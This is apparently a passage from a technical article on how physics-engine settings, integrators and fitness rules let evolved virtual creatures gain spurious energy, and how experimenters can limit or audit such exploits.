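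Reducing β has a similar effect. Miconi and Channon used β = 0.015 with a step of 0.01 seconds. A 1-centimetre gap then closes at 1.5 centimetres per second and adds about 0.0001 joules, roughly 180 times less than with β = 0.2. But the gap takes 46 steps to halve instead of about three, so a joint that comes apart stays loose for much longer.

Some engines instead prevent the correction for overlapping parts from changing the final velocities. In each substep, Rapier solves the constraints again without the forces that push the parts apart, so the energy those forces add does not remain in the simulation. In the ideal case, this reduces every kinetic energy in the table to zero.

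Moving a part can still do work even if its velocity does not change, as with the overlapping legs. It can also alter angular momentum. In the earlier example of a part swinging about a pin, closing the gap raised the part's kinetic energy by about 10 per cent. If the engine instead moves the part without changing its velocity, the kinetic energy stays the same but the angular momentum about the pin falls by about 5 per cent.

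Turning off position correction would avoid both errors but let gaps and overlaps build up. In SimBenchmark, Legged Robotics found that the Bullet engine drifted severely without position correction.

MuJoCo limits the stiffness of its constraints rather than the speed of correction. Each constraint behaves like a damped spring, and a stiffer spring has a shorter time constant. By default, a MuJoCo safety setting keeps the time constant at two time steps or more. For a critically damped spring with natural frequency ω and a time step *h*, this keeps *h*ω at or below about 0.5. Such a spring becomes unstable under semi-implicit Euler at 0.83.

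Limiting the stiffness of contacts makes the floor softer when the time steps are long. With MuJoCo's default step of 0.002 seconds and the stiffest permitted contact, a part that lands at 1 metre per second sinks in by about 1.5 millimetres. With the 0.05-second step that Taylor and Massey used in their own engine, it would sink in by nearly 4 centimetres, far enough that a small foot could disappear into the floor.

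### Limits on bodies and muscles

Restricting the creatures can make an engine's errors harder to exploit. Under Sims's muscle rule, a flap half as large in every dimension can oscillate 5.7 times as fast if the torque per unit of angle stays the same. An experimenter who doubles the minimum size of a part could therefore use time steps 5.7 times as long without simulating the fastest flap less accurately. But the larger minimum would also exclude small fins and feet that might have worked well in real water or on real ground. The soft-robot team's minimum body size had a similar drawback.

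A less restrictive repair ties a muscle's strength to the smaller of the two parts it connects instead of the larger. Halving the flap then raises its frequency only 2.8-fold. Creatures can still have small parts, but the muscle that moves a small flap on a large trunk is much weaker.

Limiting a motor's speed and torque also limits its power. Miconi and Channon capped each motor's target speed at 4 radians per second and listed its maximum strength as 4 newtons. If this means a torque of 4 newton-metres, each motor can supply at most 16 watts, and a creature with the maximum of 11 limbs at most 160 watts in total. An energy audit can use this figure even if nobody recorded the muscles' actual work. Such limits are not enough on their own, since some of Taylor and Massey's creatures exploded despite them. Later versions of their engine offered muscles much like those of Miconi and Channon.

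Sims also removed unsuitable creatures before their trials. He gave zero fitness to any creature with more than a set number of parts and discarded those whose parts still overlapped after the short preliminary simulation. If the first generation had too few creatures with positive fitness to fill the survivor places, the program generated more at random.

Without the overlap check, a creature could win a jumping contest with no working muscles. The energy from a 5-centimetre overlap between body parts would be enough to lift the earlier two-part jumper by about 0.3 metres. The experimenter must also stop the parts moving after the preliminary simulation, or the creature may start the trial with the energy released during that simulation.

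Miconi and Channon rejected overlapping offspring before simulating them and created new ones until they found a viable creature. This avoided wasting trials, but the check covered only limbs that were not directly connected. Neither this check nor Sims's prevents a creature from pressing its limbs into each other once the simulation starts. Miconi and Channon also began scoring after one eighth of the 100-second trial to penalise creatures that fell over. This delay would also exclude much of the distance gained from an initial burst of spurious energy.

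### Penalties in the score

A fitness function can penalize a creature for energy that its muscles did not supply. Suppose a swimmer in Sims's water gets 3 joules per cycle from its muscles and another 2 from the physics engine. The power needed to cruise rises with the square of the speed, so if the same share of both goes into forward motion, the muscles alone would sustain √(3/5), or 77 per cent, of the observed speed. Multiplying the score by 0.77 would remove the advantage without eliminating a creature that also has a good gait.

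Recording a creature's mechanical energy takes little extra computing time, which an older edition of the MuJoCo manual describes as usually negligible. Once this energy audit affects the score, selection also favours creatures that exploit its gaps. For example, if the audit misses some of the friction at the feet, a creature can gain energy from the engine and lose it through that friction without being penalised.

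A simpler repair is to give zero fitness to any creature that moves faster than its muscles could drive it. For example, a swimmer whose muscles supply at most 5 watts and whose trunk has a drag coefficient of 5 kilograms per second cannot cruise faster than 1 metre per second on muscle power alone. But a creature with a real gait of 0.5 metres per second could still use simulator errors to double its speed, which takes four times the power, without breaking the limit. Taylor and Massey's rule for stopping exploded creatures had the same weakness.

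A jumping creature that starts at rest can raise its centre of mass by at most its total muscle work divided by its weight. For example, a 2-kilogram creature whose muscles have done 8 joules of work can rise by at most about 0.41 metres. The limit should use all the work done up to the top of the jump, because a creature can legitimately build up energy over several strokes.

### Simulation without momentum

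Quasi-static simulation removes kinetic energy. The engine slightly changes the length or angle of a joint, finds a position in which all the forces balance, and repeats. The body carries no velocity from one step to the next, so twitching cannot build up energy.

Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used this method in 2000 to evolve robots made of bars and motors that changed length. Their engine found each new position by minimising energy. They built some of the robots with a 3D printer. According to Taylor and Massey, the real robots moved in much the same way as the simulated ones, and the quantitative differences came largely from the simplified physics.

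The method works for slow crawling because kinetic energy matters little at low speeds. For a body 0.2 metres tall moving at 0.1 metres per second, the kinetic energy is about 0.25 per cent of the energy needed to lift the body by its own height, compared with about 25 per cent at 1 metre per second.

Miconi and Channon point out that running and jumping are impossible because a body in mid-air has no position in which the forces balance. A swimmer could not glide between strokes either. A tall creature could still gain distance by falling over, since the engine would move it from an unstable position to a stable one further along the floor. Faulty position corrections could also keep moving a creature forwards.

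### Damping and fast gaits

Heavy joint damping preserves momentum but increases the power needed for fast movement. With ordinary viscous damping and the same stroke length, moving a joint five times as fast takes 25 times as much power. A muscle that can easily drive a slow walk may be unable to drive a fast hop, even though the hop obeys the laws of physics.

An implicit integrator can have the same effect even when the model has no damping. For a simple spring, MuJoCo's discrete integrator is equivalent to implicit Euler. With a step of 0.002 seconds, an undamped leg that oscillates at 2 Hz loses about 15 per cent of its energy in each cycle. At 10 Hz it loses more than half. For a creature that relies on fast elastic rebounds, it is misleading to call the integrator "slightly" more damped than implicitfast, as MuJoCo's documentation does for steps that are short enough for both.

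Stronger damping might have removed the "bouncers" that Miconi and Channon evolved, along with any exploits, leaving mainly crawlers and snakes. Bouncers moved one or more joints back and forth very quickly and used the momentum to jump forwards. In the best ones, the propelling part completed exactly one cycle per jump. The researchers report that their most efficient creatures jumped constantly.

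The time-step test can also reveal numerical damping, because a physically valid gait slowed by such damping should speed up when the time step is shortened. Damping that the experimenter deliberately added to the model will not shrink with the time step, so it needs a separate test.

### The engine comparison of 2015

In 2015, Erez and colleagues compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX by building the same models in each. The first four columns of the table give the speeds they measured, in thousands of steps per second. The last column gives an estimate of the computing time for a ten-second trial, based on each engine's grasping speed and the longest time step at which it kept an object in a robot hand.

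| Engine | Humanoid | Five-link chain | 27 loose capsules | Grasping hand | Ten-second grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 4.8 | 22.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 110 s |
| Havok | 5 | 23.8 | 6.2 | 3.7 | not tested |
| MuJoCo (Euler) | 14.5 | 243.2 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 0.1 s |
| ODE | 9.1 | 36 | 23.7 | 6 | 7 s |
| PhysX | 3.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3 | 1.7 s |

ODE and MuJoCo took almost the same time per step on the hand, but ODE needed steps 64 times shorter, so steps per second are a poor guide to the computing time an evolutionary run needs. MuJoCo was fastest on the jointed models and slowest on the loose capsules, where ODE was fastest.

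Different engines also did best on different conservation tests. MuJoCo's Runge–Kutta integrator conserved energy best on both the floating humanoid and the five-link chain. The chain had frictionless hinges, so its energy and angular momentum should have stayed constant. On the humanoid, ODE conserved angular momentum very well despite its simpler integrator, probably because it treated rotational forces partly implicitly. The engines that stored each body's position separately conserved linear momentum best, and did even better with longer time steps.

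The researchers, who developed MuJoCo, left features that matter for evolved creatures out of their tests. Their collision shapes were spheres, capsules and a flat floor, and contacts had no adjustable bounce. Sims's jumpers struck the corners of their blocks together, so they could have exploited an error that none of these tests would reveal.

The choice of engine does not always matter much. Erez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a robust walking controller behaved similarly in ODE, Bullet, Havok and Vortex. But evolving a creature in only one engine does not select for this kind of robustness.

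In Legged Robotics' energy test on a four-legged robot, MuJoCo with Runge–Kutta ranked first and the team's own RaiSim second. ODE, which ranked first for momentum, was fourth of five. The elastic-ball tests excluded MuJoCo because users could not control how bouncy its soft contacts were.

### Current engines and their defaults

Results from 2015 are weak evidence about current versions of these engines, but the 2026 pendulum test by Wang and colleagues shows that engines can still gain or lose energy at their default settings.

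MuJoCo still defaults to semi-implicit Euler integration with a step of 0.002 seconds. Its soft contacts let bodies overlap slightly, and its solver accounts for muscle and other forces when calculating the contact force. According to MuJoCo's documentation, a plain penalty spring ignores those forces, so the simulation has to keep correcting the resulting errors, which makes it unstable. Users can record kinetic and potential energy as sensor readings, which makes energy audits easier to automate.

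MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) dates the official release of MuJoCo Warp, the version for graphics processors, to February 2026. Newton can use MuJoCo as its solver, and by default it then also uses MuJoCo's collision detection. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* describes an option to supply contacts from Newton's own system instead, so an audit with one set of contacts does not cover the other.

A limit on correction speed matters most in a solver that closes gaps quickly, such as the PhysX solver with β fixed at 1. Rapier has such a limit, and by default it also limits a body's speed to 400 metres per second. A 1-kilogram part at that speed has 80,000 joules of kinetic energy, so the speed limit may help keep the simulation stable but will not stop a creature from gaining a few joules.

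### Patches and proven limits

Patching an engine each time someone finds an exploit takes little work at first, because everything else can stay the same. But creatures can then evolve to exploit another error, and those evolved before the patch may not be comparable with those evolved after it. A proven limit on energy can rule out a whole class of exploits in advance, if its assumptions hold.

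Semi-implicit Euler has such a limit for muscle forces. If a constant force *F* acts on a part of mass *m* during one step, the kinetic energy changes by

*F* × distance moved − (*hF*)²/2*m*

The second term equals the extra energy that explicit Euler adds, but with the opposite sign, so a muscle can never give a part more energy than the work it does. A spring can still cause an energy gain, because the integrator holds its force constant during a step when the force should change.

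Implicit Euler extends the limit to springs. It uses the spring force at the end of the step, and for a part that moves a distance Δ*x* on a spring of stiffness *k*, the total energy changes by

muscle work − (*hF*)²/2*m* − ½*k*(Δ*x*)²

where *F* is now the total force on the part. Both errors remove energy. The limit even holds for a part landing on a flat penalty floor, provided the force depends only on depth and grows with it. These guarantees survive muscles, and some contacts, but at the price of numerical damping.

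They do not cover collision detection. An overlap detected late, or a sudden change in the direction of the push, can still add spring energy without any force doing work. The proof also assumes that the engine computes the end-of-step force exactly, but MuJoCo's discrete integrator approximates it. The approximation is exact for a simple linear spring but not for every jointed body. Limiting energy also does not prevent a momentum leak.

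A proof of energy conservation can fail outside its assumptions. In April 2026, MuJoCo's developers added a midpoint method for spinning bodies that conserved the rotational energy of a single free body almost perfectly when no outside torque acted on it. In May, they restricted the method because it added energy in fluids and when bodies touched. It held outside forces constant through each step, much like the simple penalty spring that adds energy to a bounce.

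In July, MuJoCo's developers replaced the midpoint method with one that also works with contacts and in fluids. A spinning free body no longer gains energy when no force acts on it, but a tumbling body slowly loses some. The fraction lost per step is roughly proportional to (*h*ω)², where ω is now the rate of rotation, so halving the step halves the loss per second. The developers recommend Runge–Kutta for tumbling bodies that must conserve energy for a long time in a vacuum.

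The guarantee applies only to free bodies without jointed parts, so it does not cover a typical virtual creature. For closed loops, the April release also added a missing acceleration term to some joint constraints. This correction made four-bar linkages much more stable, but MuJoCo's developers do not claim that it gives them a general energy limit.

A user can also remove a guarantee by changing the forces. MuJoCo lets users define damping as

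*av* + *bv*|*v*| + *cv*³

where *v* is the speed of the joint and the force acts in the opposite direction. With *a* = 1, *b* = −3 and *c* = 1, the formula gives −1 at a speed of 1, so the "damping" pushes the joint forwards and adds energy. MuJoCo gives the conditions that prevent this but leaves the user to check them. An experimenter who lets these coefficients evolve would need to enforce the conditions for every mutation, because selection for speed would favour creatures that broke them.

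For a new experiment, an integrator with a proven limit is usually a better starting point than explicit Euler with patches. Collision detection will still need patches because the proof doesn't cover its errors. If the limit comes from strong numerical damping, the experimenter can evolve creatures with that integrator and then test the fastest ones with shorter steps. Another option is to use a less damped method from the start and audit the winners' energy, which takes more work but is less likely to discard a good hopping or running gait.
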